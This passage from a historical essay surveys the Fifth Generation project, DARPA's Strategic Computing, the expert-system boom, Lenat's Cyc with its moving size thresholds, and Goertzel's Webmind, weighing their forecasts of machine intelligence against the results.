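5. It looks for a child of Ken, finds Yumi and prints her name.

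If each successful match counts as one inference, reaching the answer took four inferences. The programmer never had to explain how to search, because Prolog tries the possibilities automatically.

The same method works for language. Fuchi (1987), in *The FGCS Project and Machine Translation Systems*, gave the grammar rule that a sentence consists of a noun phrase and a verb phrase. This rule translates almost symbol for symbol into Prolog, whose ordinary search can then analyse sentences without a separate parsing program.

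Several processors can work on the question about Hana at once. If one tries Aiko while another tries Ken, the dead end doesn't delay the answer. But each processor needs its own copy of every guess made so far, since Y is Aiko for one and Ken for the other. Dividing the rule's two conditions between processors is harder. One processor, looking for a child of Hana, may choose Aiko while another, looking for anybody who has a child, chooses Ken. These guesses conflict, so the machine has to withdraw one. In a long chain of reasoning, other processors will already have used the withdrawn guess, and the machine must find and undo their work too.

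Furukawa called Prolog's lack of any notion of concurrency a serious problem. After studying languages by Shapiro and by Keith Clark and Steve Gregory in London, ICOT's Kazunori Ueda designed a replacement called Guarded Horn Clauses (GHC). Each GHC rule has a test called a guard. When several rules might apply, the machine commits to one whose guard succeeds and discards the rest. A process that needs a missing value waits until another process supplies it. Because the machine never has to undo a choice, a thousand processors can work without interfering with one another.

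GHC gave up Prolog's automatic search. Once a GHC program had committed to Aiko, it could not go back and try Ken, so the programmer had to write the search out, for example by collecting all of Hana's children in a list and examining each one. Furukawa considered GHC the project's most important achievement, and it was a good language for parallel machines. But automatic search was much of what had made logic programming attractive for handling knowledge, so ICOT linked knowledge processing to parallel hardware only by giving up part of that appeal.

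### How fast the machines were

ICOT's first machine had one processor and a target of 30,000 inferences a second. Furukawa did not give a total for the final parallel inference machines, but it can be estimated from his forecasts. He expected a circuit board in 2000 to perform about 20 million inferences a second, 100 times as many as the board that held one processor of the parallel machine. Each processor would therefore perform about 200,000, and a thousand of them would reach 200 million if they lost no time exchanging messages, though real programs do lose time this way. In theory, then, the technology reached the lower part of the target range. Furukawa thought a machine the size of a large cabinet might reach the upper end, a billion, by about 2000.

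McCarthy had therefore been right about the engineering. ICOT also measured a large gain on an ordinary computer. Its older grammar program, in Prolog, took 112.5 seconds to analyse a 21-word English sentence with five possible structures. A newer program, designed for parallel execution and written in GHC, took 1.75 seconds. (The test covered grammar only, and the two programs used different compilers, so the comparison is not quite like for like.)

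Inference speed rose from 30,000 to many millions of inferences a second, and the researchers used the parallel machines for chip design, theorem proving, genetic data and legal reasoning. The resulting programs were respectable but specialised, and none showed anything like general intelligence. This is fairly good evidence that slow inference was not the main obstacle to machine intelligence. It is weaker evidence about what fast inference could do with a large store of everyday knowledge, which ICOT never built.

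### The verdicts of 1992

The project cost 54.15 billion yen, or about $417 million. On 5 June 1992, *The New York Times* reported that it was "fizzling to a close" (story reproduced in Watkins, *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*). According to the newspaper, ICOT had missed many of its goals and had not produced technology that Japan's computer industry wanted, and the government was now offering the software free to anyone, including foreigners. Fuchi replied that critics who had called the project reckless ten years earlier were now complaining that it had not achieved such grand goals.

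That summer ICOT held an evaluation workshop. Uchida and Fuchi, in *Preface*, wrote that the researchers had solved most of the technical problems and completed the prototype. Tärnlund, in *FGCS Project Evaluation Report*, called the project an "outstanding success". Treleaven (1992), in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, also called it a major success but conceded that some forecasts about speech processing had been too ambitious. He defended the choice of logic, arguing that there had been no alternative in 1982, when neural networks were "a good seven years away". These opinions came from specialists, but ICOT had asked its own foreign collaborators for the evaluations, and they were unlikely to be its harshest judges.

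Nakamura and Shibuya (1996) argued in *Japan's technology policy* that critics had judged the project by the wrong standard. They held that its goal was basic research for the benefit of the international community, not industrial competitiveness, and that it had met this goal. Shapiro's notes are the best check on this claim because he made them before anybody knew the outcome. They support the argument about original research, but they also record that the ultimate goal was systems suitable for the major applications of the next decade. Fuchi likewise wrote in 1987 that ICOT's researchers expected the inference machine to replace general-purpose computers.

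ICOT's researchers had set out to replace ordinary computers. They wrote their software for ICOT's own machines, so few people elsewhere could run it. In 1993, a two-year follow-on project began to move the software to ordinary computers that ran Unix, a common operating system.

### Washington's answer

Treleaven thought the project's influence on how other governments organised research was among its main achievements. Britain started the Alvey programme, and Europe started ESPRIT. American companies formed MCC, a research consortium in Texas where the Cyc project began. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started Strategic Computing.

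*Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history that DARPA commissioned and then stopped funding, traces DARPA's programme to several causes. Japan's project worried Congress, the Reagan administration was expanding the defence budget, and researchers believed that better chips and parallel computers had made AI practical. Japan's project probably affected the programme's timing and promotion more than its research agenda, much of which DARPA was already funding.

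DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983) proposed spending about $600 million over five years on machines with "human-like, 'intelligent' capabilities for planning and reasoning". It illustrated the need with a radar from a recent war. Enemy aircraft approached in groups of four and then scattered in four directions. The radar's computer kept following the middle of the group until it had lost all four, and engineers at home needed several days to correct the program. DARPA wanted computers that could handle such surprises themselves.

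Robert Kahn, who headed DARPA's computing office, wanted to improve the technology broadly and let uses emerge. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, thought Congress would not pay for that, so he built the proposal around three military systems. Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* follows each from proposal to result.

### A vehicle, a co-pilot and a naval planner

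The army's system was a driverless reconnaissance vehicle. DARPA estimated that it would need a computer that performed 10 to 100 billion instructions a second, while existing machines performed 30 or 40 million. Clinton Kelly, who ran the project, asked experienced vision researchers what milestones would be reasonable. He thought their answers were too cautious and added about 20 per cent. They objected, and the two sides compromised.

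The contractor, Martin Marietta, put cameras and computers into a three-metre-high white box on eight wheels. In its first public test, in May 1985, the vehicle followed a road for 1,016 metres in 1,060 seconds, slower than a person walks. It steered by vision for 870 metres and relied on stored estimates for the rest. In November it passed a harder test with a sharp curve and a T-junction, though it often behaved erratically. By 1987 it had driven across open country around gullies, bushes and rocks on a route it had planned itself.

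The programs were narrower than their successes suggested. Roland and Shiman describe a vehicle whose performance changed with the position of the sun. Shadows, road repairs, dirt tracked onto the asphalt and the glitter of polished pebbles also caused it problems. A program that assumed flat ground failed on hills, a program for hills failed on curves, and one that handled both was too slow for the computers on board. One obstacle-avoidance program worked on roads but not in a car park.

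The schedule added to the problems of DARPA's Autonomous Land Vehicle. Universities were supposed to supply better vision programs, but DARPA signed some of their contracts only after the first demonstration. It also kept adding demonstrations, and Martin Marietta's engineers used whatever would pass the next one. After the November 1987 test, Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon told a review panel that the work was "too much demo-driven". DARPA dropped the milestones and cancelled the vehicle, which the army had never asked for, in April 1988.

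The air force's system, the Pilot's Associate, was meant to advise a fighter pilot using five cooperating expert systems. In March 1988 it handled a simulated flight correctly, including a stuck fuel valve and an evasive manoeuvre, but it needed 180 minutes to process 30 minutes of flying. Its designers expected faster computers to close that gap in a few years, and they were about right. Other problems stopped the project around 1991. The expert systems gave conflicting advice until Lockheed's engineers found a way to infer what the pilot was trying to do, and the software still could not recognise certain manoeuvres or predict where the aircraft would end up.

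The navy's Battle Management system did what its users wanted. Developers installed it at Pearl Harbor beside the Pacific Fleet's headquarters and gave it the same live data the headquarters received, and naval officers tested each version. By 1987 it could do some planning work in 90 minutes that had previously taken 15 hours. It had the narrowest job of the three systems, with well-defined tasks, orderly data and people to check every answer. The vehicle had the least orderly surroundings and did worst, although one programme is a small sample for drawing a general rule.

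Carnegie Mellon, meanwhile, was testing its own vehicle with DARPA money and no public deadlines. At first the vehicle moved at ten centimetres a second. In 1988 Dean Pomerleau, a student at the university, trained a small neural network on about 1,200 simulated pictures of roads, and it steered roughly as well as the hand-written programs. By 1990 the network was ready for the Pennsylvania Turnpike. In 1995 a later system that combined this approach with a model of the road steered a car from Washington to San Diego, driving 98 per cent of the way without help. DARPA's decision to fund self-driving vehicles was reasonable, but the method that worked was one that textbooks of the time dismissed in a sentence or two.

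### The general tool, and the end of the money

DARPA wanted a more ambitious piece of AI to underlie the demonstrators, a generic expert system that could reason in any field once somebody had given it that field's rules. This was in effect a revival of the General Problem Solver, with room for a great deal of knowledge. DARPA hired two young companies, IntelliCorp and Teknowledge, to build versions of it. Feigenbaum, who had campaigned for the public money, had helped to found both companies.

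The specification for IntelliCorp's tool included representing different kinds of knowledge, reasoning about several hypothetical situations at once, falling back on default assumptions, planning its own work and explaining its conclusions. Researchers had built programs with each of these abilities, but nobody had combined them all. Teknowledge's version arrived late and fell short. Frederick Hayes-Roth, who led the work, concluded that for the near term developers would have to supply the intelligence to make the parts work together.

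Jack Schwartz, a mathematician and computer scientist from New York University, took over DARPA's computing office in 1987. He had already argued in print that expert systems succeeded through clever programming for each subject, not through any general principle. If he was right, a generic expert system was impossible for the time being. He gave each contractor fifteen minutes to justify its funding. IntelliCorp and Teknowledge learned that their funding would end by 1990.

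The programme had already lost funding in 1986. Schwartz's arrival was the immediate cause of DARPA's shift to high-performance computing, which kept the parallel machines but dropped the goal of machine intelligence. The underlying cause was that the AI research had not produced parts that the demonstrators could use. Speech recognition was an exception. By 1987 a Carnegie Mellon program could recognise 1,000 words in real time with more than 90 per cent accuracy. Roland and Shiman put the extra spending on computer research between 1983 and 1993 at $1 billion.

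### The market for expertise

Companies had their own reasons for buying expert systems. The usual example was XCON, which a Carnegie Mellon researcher wrote for the computer maker DEC. Customers ordered DEC's machines in thousands of combinations, and XCON's 480 original rules checked that the parts of each order would work together. DEC claimed savings of more than $40 million a year from XCON and a related program. The chemical company DuPont had 100 expert systems in use and 500 in development. Sales of AI products and services grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988, according to a textbook Muehlhauser quotes.

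To build such a system, a "knowledge engineer" interviewed a specialist, wrote down rules, ran them on test cases and went back to the specialist whenever the program was wrong. Engineers then had to update the rules as products and prices changed. By 1989 DEC employed 59 technical staff to maintain its expert systems. Few other companies could afford that, and a shortage of AI specialists had pushed up wages. Firms that had bought the software to save on experts had to hire new ones to maintain it. Database software, which didn't need a specialist's judgement rewritten every year, also moved from universities to the market at about the same time and became a permanent industry, so immature technology and academic founders do not explain the collapse.

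The hardware business fell faster. Most American AI researchers wrote their programs in Lisp, a language designed by McCarthy that ran slowly on ordinary computers. Two firms that came out of MIT, Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc., sold expensive workstations with processors built for Lisp. By 1987 general-purpose workstations had become powerful enough to displace these machines, and the same later happened to other makers of special AI hardware. The move away from Lisp also affected Teknowledge. General Motors, one of its main investors, wanted expert systems in the widely used language C, but the company's second DARPA contract did not cover translating them from Lisp. Teknowledge merged with another firm in 1989, and the stock market delisted the merged company in 1993 because its shares were rarely traded.

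Drew McDermott described much of this in advance at the 1984 panel where he warned of an AI winter. He asked the audience to imagine that within five years DARPA's vehicles would fail to move, the Fifth Generation would lead nowhere, Japan's government would leave computing, every start-up would fail, and researchers would rename their projects to get funding. He considered this unlikely. In fact, the vehicles did move, some firms survived, and Japan immediately started another national computing programme. Even so, the direction of his scenario was far closer to events than the sales forecasts were.

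### Whether anyone was forecasting general intelligence

Muehlhauser concluded that the excitement of these years was mainly about narrow, saleable programs, and this fits the companies well. DEC, for example, wanted correct orders. Even the press was cautious. *Fortune* opened a 1982 article by comparing genuine machine intelligence to the Industrial Revolution, but spent the rest on how hard simple programs were to write, and expected computer thought to stay near "the idiot level" for years. Two years later the magazine reported that Marvin Minsky and Roger Schank, another prominent AI researcher, thought expert systems relied largely on twenty-year-old techniques that cheaper computers had made practical.

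Moto-oka wrote of matching human intelligence, DARPA wrote of human-like reasoning, and those who ordered the generic expert system saw it as a direct step towards a general machine. But neither MITI nor DARPA set a date for general intelligence or described a test for it, so the 1980s add little to the list of missed AGI dates.

The evidence about method is stronger. Both governments expected that faster inference over more hand-written rules would produce machines that could handle much broader tasks. Together they spent about $1.4 billion on that idea and the hardware for it, but the programs that worked were the ones with the narrowest tasks. The Japanese and American results are not independent, however, because American researchers largely shared ICOT's view of intelligence, and some had used ICOT's plans to argue for their own funding.

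## Cyc, from 1984: common sense written by hand

Neither the Japanese nor the American programme built a large store of everyday knowledge. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, thought that the lack of one was holding back all of AI. In 1984 he moved to MCC, the research consortium in Texas, to write one by hand. He called it Cyc, after "encyclopedia". He worked on it until his death in 2023, and the company he founded, Cycorp, still sells it.

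### Two programs that ran dry

Lenat's reasons came from two programs he had written. For his 1976 doctoral thesis he wrote AM, the Automated Mathematician, and gave it 115 concepts from set theory and about 250 heuristics. AM kept a list of tasks scored by how promising they looked, and always did the highest-scoring one next. Under one heuristic, when a concept had very few examples, AM loosened the definition and looked again. In this way AM arrived at the natural numbers, the prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. Lenat watched the results and supplied the familiar names.

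After a while AM stopped finding anything interesting. In *Cyc*, a long and openly hostile history from 2025, Liu reports Lenat's explanation that each good discovery drew on about 24 heuristics and each heuristic contributed to about 24 discoveries. Multiplying either the number of discoveries or the number of heuristics by 24 gives the number of pairings between them, so the two numbers must be roughly equal. A program with 250 heuristics would therefore make a few hundred discoveries and stop, unless somebody added more heuristics.

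Lenat designed his next program, EURISKO, to find new heuristics as well. In 1981 he used it to enter a tournament of the science-fiction game Traveller, in which players design war fleets on a budget of a trillion credits. Most players brought about 20 large ships. EURISKO's fleet had 96 ships, 75 of them slow, heavily armoured and full of small missiles. In a typical round the fleet lost 15 ships and destroyed five, so after four rounds it would have had 36 left and its opponent none. Most opponents worked this out and resigned. Lenat won again the next year, under changed rules.

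Lenat gave himself 60 per cent of the credit for the win and EURISKO 40, because every morning he deleted its bad heuristics and added better ones. The other finalist in 1981 had reached much the same design without EURISKO, which suggests that the design exploited a weakness in the game. EURISKO also ran out of discoveries. Heuristics for finding heuristics multiplied its output, but the supply of those was limited as well.

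Lenat concluded that people avoid this fate because they know so much about so many things. *CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985) gives the example of a doctor who is stuck on a case, thinks of the disease as an enemy army and decides to contain it. The doctor has to know a little about war to do that. Lenat later wrote that learning happens "at the fringe of what one already knows", which implies that a program that knows almost nothing can learn very little.

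Expert systems had the same gap. Lenat liked to tell a story about a medical program that diagnosed his rusty car with measles because he had truthfully answered that the patient had reddish spots.

### A forecast that could fail

*CYC* (Lenat, 1995), an article in a computing journal, described the plan Lenat had begun with his colleague Mary Shepherd. They would write about a million axioms, statements that a program takes as given. These would form a critical mass that let Cyc gather the rest by reading and by machine learning from the mid-1990s. The forecast could be checked because it specified an amount, a date and an event. Lenat added that they had started "knowing we had little chance of success".

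The 1985 paper measured the work in encyclopaedia articles, which the team sorted into about 400 kinds. They planned to encode one article of each kind by 1988 and about 30,000 articles by 1993, mostly by copying and editing similar entries. One paragraph took a person about a day, so they expected to need 150 person-years, or 20 people for seven or eight years.

The paper also named measures of progress, and it was more explicit than most proposals for general AI about what would count as failure. One measure was how often a new article forced the team to extend the language in which Cyc stored its knowledge. If the extensions never tailed off, the team would have to redesign the language. They admitted that they had no good fallback if they missed the milestone of encoding one article of each kind.

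The team soon found that the articles were the smaller part of the job. John McCarthy had pointed them to two sentences: Napoleon died on St Helena, and Wellington was saddened. A reader infers that Wellington was still alive and had heard the news. To reach the same conclusion, a program needs to be told that only living people react to events, that news of famous people travels, and that old enemies take an interest in each other. So the team began to record what writers assume their readers already know. For example, they recorded that you have to be awake to eat, and that cutting a lump of peanut butter in half gives you two lumps of peanut butter, but cutting a table in half does not give you two tables.

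### How Cyc reasons

Nearly all such statements have exceptions. You can usually see a person's nose but not their heart. However, you can't see their nose in the dark, and you can see their heart during heart surgery. In ordinary logic, a program can prove anything from a single contradiction, so a million everyday statements would quickly become useless.

Cyc treats almost every assertion as a default, true unless something more specific overrides it. It files each assertion under one or more contexts, such as "total darkness" or "driving a car", and each context lists its assumptions. When defaults still conflict, the program collects the arguments for and against each answer and compares them. The team first attached a number to each assertion to show how certain it was, but dozens of people were making up figures like 0.99982 for hundreds of thousands of rules. The team then replaced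 most of the numbers with statements that one assertion is less likely than another.

Lenat often used a pair of sentences to show why machines need this knowledge. In "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", the word "they" means the police. If we change "feared" to "advocated", it means the demonstrators. The following simplified rules, written for illustration, show how Cyc's method can work out what "they" means in the first sentence.

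1. The program records what is clear. The police made an arrest, they arrested the demonstrators, and the reason was that somebody feared violence. That somebody is either the police or the demonstrators.

2. It tries the police. By default, police try to prevent violence, and people act to prevent what they fear. Arresting people who might cause violence is one way to act. These rules connect the fear to the arrest, so they make an argument for the police.

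3. It tries the demonstrators. By default, frightened people go home or ask for help, which doesn't explain an arrest. Police also don't usually arrest people for being frightened, which is an argument against this reading.

4. It compares the arguments and chooses the police.

With "advocated", step 2 fails because police don't usually advocate violence, and step 3 succeeds because police do arrest people who advocate it. Either answer can change with context. If an earlier sentence describes officers locking up demonstrators to save them from an armed mob, the frightened people may well be the demonstrators.

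Lenat and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a critic of language models, worked through another case in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023). A person sees their daughter take her first step, and the program has to work out whether the person is smiling. Six everyday rules are enough, including that people love their children and that a first step is an achievement. The program assumes that the person is not smiling, combines the rules two at a time, and reaches a contradiction after about half a dozen more reasoning steps. It concludes that the person is probably smiling, and the chain of reasoning is the explanation.

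But Cyc has tens of millions of rules, and a program that tries them in pairs faces the same combinatorial explosion that had troubled the General Problem Solver. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, recalled that Lenat at first saw the search for correct inferences as the main problem. His team dealt with it by writing more than 1,100 special-purpose reasoners. One balances chemical equations. Another works out in advance which things lie inside which others, so it can look up in a single step whether Austin is in the Milky Way.

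Cyc kept a general theorem prover as a last resort. Lenat noticed that, over decades, more than a million queries in a row had reached it and timed out. About ten years before the 2023 paper, he quietly switched it off, and the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a little faster.

### The threshold

By 1995 Cyc had its million axioms and about 100,000 concepts, the result of a person-century of work. The team had already claimed a million assertions in 1989, but about 1990 it rewrote Cyc in a more expressive language and re-entered the knowledge. Lenat wrote in 1995 that Cyc was moving towards being able to learn by reading, and that he had very high hopes for the next ten years. In another essay that year he said that general AI was in sight.

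Cyc did not reach that point. According to Liu, by the 2020s it had about 30 million assertions and had taken about $200 million and 2,000 person-years to build. That many assertions is thirty times the critical mass, and computers had also become much faster. Yet in 2023 Lenat and Marcus still described people checking each axiom by hand before it entered the knowledge base.

Lenat's team and its visitors gave several figures for the threshold over the years. Most of the figures in the table come from Liu's collection of papers, talks and press reports.

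| Year | What Cyc held | What it needed | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | project just begun | 30,000 encyclopaedia articles | 1993 |
| 1989 | 1 million assertions, or 0.1% of common sense | 10 to 50% of common sense | 1995 |
| 1991 | not stated | about 10 million facts | 1994 or 1995 |
| 1995 | 1 million axioms | a million axioms, with the transition close | within ten years |
| 2001 | 1.5 million assertions | 100 million, as much as a typical person knows | 2007 |
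| 2015 | 15 million assertions | about 16 million (Lenat called the work 95% complete) | not stated |

The threshold went down as well as up. If a million assertions were 0.1 per cent of common sense, the 1989 threshold was at least 100 million, but two years later 10 million was enough. Estimates of Cyc's final size had a similar weakness. Marvin Minsky multiplied about 200,000 waking hours before the age of 21 by four new concepts an hour to get 800,000 concepts. Alan Kay, another computer scientist, multiplied 30,000 encyclopaedia articles by 30 concepts each to get 900,000. These calculations may indicate how much a person knows, but they don't show how much knowledge a program needs before it can learn by itself. To find that out, the team would have had to measure whether Cyc learned faster as it grew.

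If each new fact made the next one easier to add, the cost per assertion should have dropped steeply. Liu estimates that after 2015 it was about a seventh of what it had been before 2010, a modest gain for thirty years of work. Even that drop may only reflect staff writing down companies' business rules, which are easier to formalise than common sense. In 2001 Lenat expected volunteers on the internet to bring Cyc to 10 million assertions the following year, but it didn't reach that number until some time in the next decade.

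Cyc came closest to the promised learning when programs proposed facts for it to check. In a 2006 experiment, human reviewers judged about half of the resulting sentences correct. In 2009, researchers enlarged an edition of Cyc by 30 per cent with simple pattern-matching, using Cyc to reject bad candidates. The stored knowledge helped to filter new facts, but it did not enable Cyc to read, because turning ordinary English into Cyc's logical language remained an unsolved problem. The team had expected a large knowledge base to solve it.

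### Why outsiders could not judge it

For most of this time nobody outside Cycorp could check how Cyc was doing. Lenat never published the code of AM or EURISKO, and Cycorp never published the full Cyc. From 2001 it gave away a small part, OpenCyc, and it let researchers use a larger one. Between 2014 and 2016 it took most of its documentation off the internet. It withdrew OpenCyc in 2017, saying that people had mistaken the fragment for the whole, and withdrew the research edition about two years later.

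People who did get access found it hard to use. A 2010 study of the research edition, which Liu quotes, reported that a trained specialist could need several minutes to decide which context a new fact belonged in. By then Cyc had more than 20,000 contexts, some of them 50 levels deep. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025), by researchers who also want AI to reason explicitly, describes Cyc's reception outside the company as lukewarm and suggests this may be partly because Cyc was closed.

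Liu's claim that Cyc never performed on public benchmarks is slightly too strong. Cycorp's publication list includes a joint paper from a 2011 workshop of TRECVID, a public evaluation of video-search systems run by the American standards agency. But Cyc was at most one part of that team's system, and video search is a poor test of common sense.

The lack of evidence bothered sympathisers too. In 2015 Marcus and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, wrote that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of Cyc's contents, abilities or limits. The next year Davis suggested that Cycorp design its own test, since even a task the company chose itself would be better than nothing. He wrote that someone who is asked what interesting thing Cyc has done "is largely at a loss for an answer".

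Former employees have posted accounts online, some of which Liu quotes while warning that they are unverified rumours. One recalled that much of what Cyc produced for customers came from algorithms that programmers had written for the particular project, sometimes the night before a demonstration, while Lenat believed Cyc had derived the answers from general principles. Lenat and Marcus openly describe a similar practice. When Cyc was too slow for a new application, the team asked human experts how they avoided such long reasoning, and often built a new special-purpose reasoner from the answer. The knowledge engineers of the 1980s worked in a similar way.

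### What Cycorp sold

When MCC wound down in 1995, Lenat turned the project into a company. For its first fifteen years or so, about half of the company's money came from the US government, much of it for military and intelligence work. For one contract it built the Terrorism Knowledge Base, which covered more than 2,000 people and 6,500 attacks and could answer questions about them. Since 2016 its income has apparently been commercial.

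The best-documented project was with the Cleveland Clinic, a large American hospital. According to MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016), doctors typed requests such as "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window", and the program was meant to return the patients and explain why it chose them. Lenat later said that the project needed 120,000 new assertions, but that 95 per cent of the assertions Cyc used in its answers had been there already. If so, the general knowledge saved work. But the hospital may not have needed Cyc to search its records, because companies such as Oracle sold similar services without a store of common sense.

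Cycorp stayed small, with 50 to 200 staff, avoided debt and belonged mostly to its employees. Lenat said it had always made a profit. Its website now offers products for hospital operations and supply chains. According to the site, Cyc cost $100 million in its first decade, which is hard to reconcile with press reports, cited by Liu, of $60 million in total by 2002.

At a 2018 meeting of expert-system pioneers, Lenat described Cycorp as the last large expert-system company still in business. It probably survived because it sold expert systems. Customers paid for reliable answers in narrow fields, and Cycorp used the money to fund its work on general AI. The company's finances are therefore poor evidence for or against the original forecast.

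### The case for Cyc

Lenat argued that there was no shortcut to intelligence. He thought other researchers kept looking for one elegant principle because the alternative was decades of dull work. The economist Robin Hanson defended Lenat's approach on his blog in 2008, arguing that AI systems learned slowly mainly because they knew so little. Hanson conceded that many of Cyc's design choices were debatable, but he expected any serious later attempt at AI to import its knowledge, since no other knowledge base matched it in size and scope.

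Large language models depend on an enormous amount of knowledge, so Lenat was right that a general system needs it. But their builders trained neural networks on text instead of importing Cyc, and the networks learned common sense that nobody had written out as rules. In 1995 Lenat claimed that statistics and word frequencies could not settle questions like the one about the police and the demonstrators. Language models, which are statistical programs, now answer such questions routinely.

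Lenat and Marcus argued in 2023 that language models produce text that is plausible but not necessarily correct, and that a trustworthy general AI would need both language models and systems like Cyc. Each could check the other, since a language model's answer is suspect if no logical argument supports it, and a conclusion from Cyc is suspect if nothing like it appears in human writing. Cyc can also list every rule behind an answer and where the rule came from. Knees (2026), in *Linas Labor*, a column in the German newspaper *Handelsblatt*, also suggests that Lenat's work could be a key to more accurate models.

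Lenat and Marcus acknowledge that a visible chain of reasoning can still be unsound. They write that Cyc often produces arguments a hundred steps long. If each step independently held 99 per cent of the time, the conclusion would hold only about 37 per cent of the time. Real chains are more reliable when some steps are certain, such as arithmetic, but an auditor would still have to read the whole argument to find the weak steps.

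Liu raises a more basic objection. Lenat held that turning English into logic requires common sense, because the translator has to know who "they" refers to, and that a network trained from scratch could not acquire common sense. By the end he hoped that language models would do this translation for Cyc, which had never learned to do it well enough. If they can, at least one of his earlier claims is false, and much of the reason for writing the knowledge by hand disappears.

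A supporter of Cyc can reply that a translator that is usually right still needs a checker. This is a reasonable argument for using logic, but it doesn't show that Cyc should be the checker. The 2025 paper on trustworthy AI takes up Lenat and Marcus's requirements but criticizes Cyc as proprietary and complex. Showing that thirty million hand-written assertions make a better checker than the alternatives would require a public comparison, and Cycorp has not made that easy.

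## Webmind, 1997–2001

Lenat believed that a program had to know a great deal before it could learn much. Ben Goertzel, an American academic who had taught mathematics and computer science, thought that the right internal organisation mattered more, and that a program that had it could pick up its knowledge from the internet. In 1997 he and Lisa Pazer, a former Wall Street analyst, founded Intelligenesis in New York to build such a program and sell it. They later renamed the company Webmind Inc., after the program. It employed 130 people at its peak and closed in April 2001.

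*Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams* (Goertzel, 2001), written a week after the closure, is a frank account of what had happened. Goertzel was still looking for backers, so he had a motive to describe the program as nearly finished, but the essay also contains much of the evidence against that description.

### A mind made of agents

Goertzel had set out his theory of mind, which he called the psynet model, in four academic books. It treats a mind as many small programs, or agents, that detect patterns in one another, create new agents and compete for attention. In a second essay, *Webmind* (2001), he defined intelligence as "the ability to achieve complex goals in a complex environment". The theory did not specify what the agents should be, and Goertzel conceded that he had mostly learned from it how not to build a thinking machine. His first prototype, in 1994, used up the computer's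 memory and did little else.

Goertzel had also tried supercomputers. *Webmind's Digital Environment*, an unpublished chapter he wrote with his father, describes a Cray whose processors all had to do the same thing at the same time. Another machine had independent processors, but it was awkward to program and not much faster than a network of good workstations. By the mid-1990s ordinary PCs were catching up, so he chose networks of PCs and wrote the program in Java, a new language whose programs could run on almost any computer.

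This choice kept the company from failing the way the makers of Lisp machines did, since others paid to keep improving ordinary computers. It also made Goertzel too optimistic. He thought that a network of computers resembled a brain, and that working on such a network could do half of an AI developer's job. But a network only gives a program more memory and processors, and somebody still has to decide what the processors should compute.

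Webmind had three main kinds of agent. Nodes stood for things such as words, texts, concepts and goals. Links recorded relations between nodes, for example that one thing is a kind of another. Wanderers moved among the nodes and built new links. The simplified example below extends one of Goertzel's.

1. The program has stored that birds fly and that flying things can fall. It has a node for "bird", a node for "flying thing" and a node for "thing that can fall", with a link from the first to the second and from the second to the third.

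2. A user mentions birds. The "bird" node receives activation, a number that represents attention, and passes some of it along its links. The more important a node becomes, the more of the computer's time it gets.

3. The reasoning process picks "bird" because it is now important, follows the two links and adds a third, from "bird" directly to "thing that can fall".

4. Another process merges or splits important nodes to make new concepts, and the rest of the system finds out whether they are useful.

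5. The program deletes nodes and links that have become unimportant.

Webmind had to delete agents because they kept creating more, and no computer could store them all. Goertzel also used deletion to explain why a mind needs to reason. A program with a record of every bird it had read about could check whether birds can fall by searching for one that fell, but once it has deleted most of those records, it has to infer the answer.

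On top of this the team built modules for reasoning, language, evolutionary learning and what they called the psyche, which dealt with feelings, goals and motivation. Much of the reasoning module came from Pei Wang, the company's first paid employee, who had brought his own half-finished thinking machine. The evolutionary module varied and recombined small programs and kept the ones that worked best. Because all the modules used the same nodes and links, a loose association found by one could guide another. Goertzel expected general intelligence to emerge from these interactions, although no single module had it.

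Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, criticised the design in a mailing-list post while the company was still growing (Yudkowsky, 1999). He wrote that Webmind looked very much like his own best idea of two or three years earlier, which he had since abandoned. He expected it to manage the modest task of predicting financial data, but doubted that the nodes would produce patterns much more powerful than whatever the programmers had put in.

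He also expected trouble with the number of data formats. If every type of node needs special code to work with every other type, ten types need 45 pieces of code, and a hundred types, about as many as Webmind eventually had, need 4,950. The shared format for links avoided some of this work, and the team was reducing the number of types during 2000, so this objection was probably the less serious of the two. Only a full trial of the program could answer the other objection, and the company never reached that stage.

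### Teaching a baby

The team had the most trouble with language. They first tried to have the program learn it by finding patterns in text, but this did not work very well. They then added databases of grammatical rules written by linguists. Goertzel regarded this as a partial solution, because a real mind would have to adapt such rules through its own learning.

Karin Verspoor, who directed the language work, made a similar point to a New Jersey newspaper (Sherwood 2000, *Artificial IQ*). A child who hears "cup" while somebody points at a green cup eventually understands that cups need not be green. She said programmers can write down how a cup differs from a glass, but they will reach a dead end unless the system has the tools to learn for itself.

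The team responded by treating Webmind as an infant. They designed an interface with a chat window and buttons for reward and punishment, and gave the program a small world of computer files that it could move, open and change. One node represented happiness. Its value rose when a user pressed the reward button, when the people using the program were happy, and when the program found something interesting. The program would then look for actions that raised that value.

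Goertzel expected Webmind to understand human conversation by analogy with its own digital world, relating moving to a new house to moving a file between directories, and eating to breaking a text into parts. It would also have to learn procedures, which the team called schemas, by generating small programs, testing them against a goal and recombining the successful ones. Learning this way took so much computing power that he planned to spread the work over thousands or even millions of volunteers' PCs on the internet.

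When the company closed, the team had not yet got the analogies to work. Goertzel thought this might take a few more months. For the following year, he also planned to have people write common-sense facts by hand in a logical language, as Lenat's staff had done for the previous seventeen years. He meant this only to supplement learning from experience, which the system could not yet do.

### Investors who could not judge it

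The first money came from Pazer's family in early 1998 and was enough for about three months. The founders did not expect to finish a thinking machine in that time, so they planned to live on income from a simpler product, a program that would read the news and predict financial markets.

It sold slowly. Tom Petzinger, a columnist at *The Wall Street Journal*, wrote about the company, and wealthy readers sent enough money to keep it going for another half-year. A friend then lent a substantial sum, which lasted until a small venture capital firm in Chicago invested. One of the firm's partners was a friend of Pazer's brother-in-law. More than once, money reached the company's account a couple of hours before the pay cheques had to go out.

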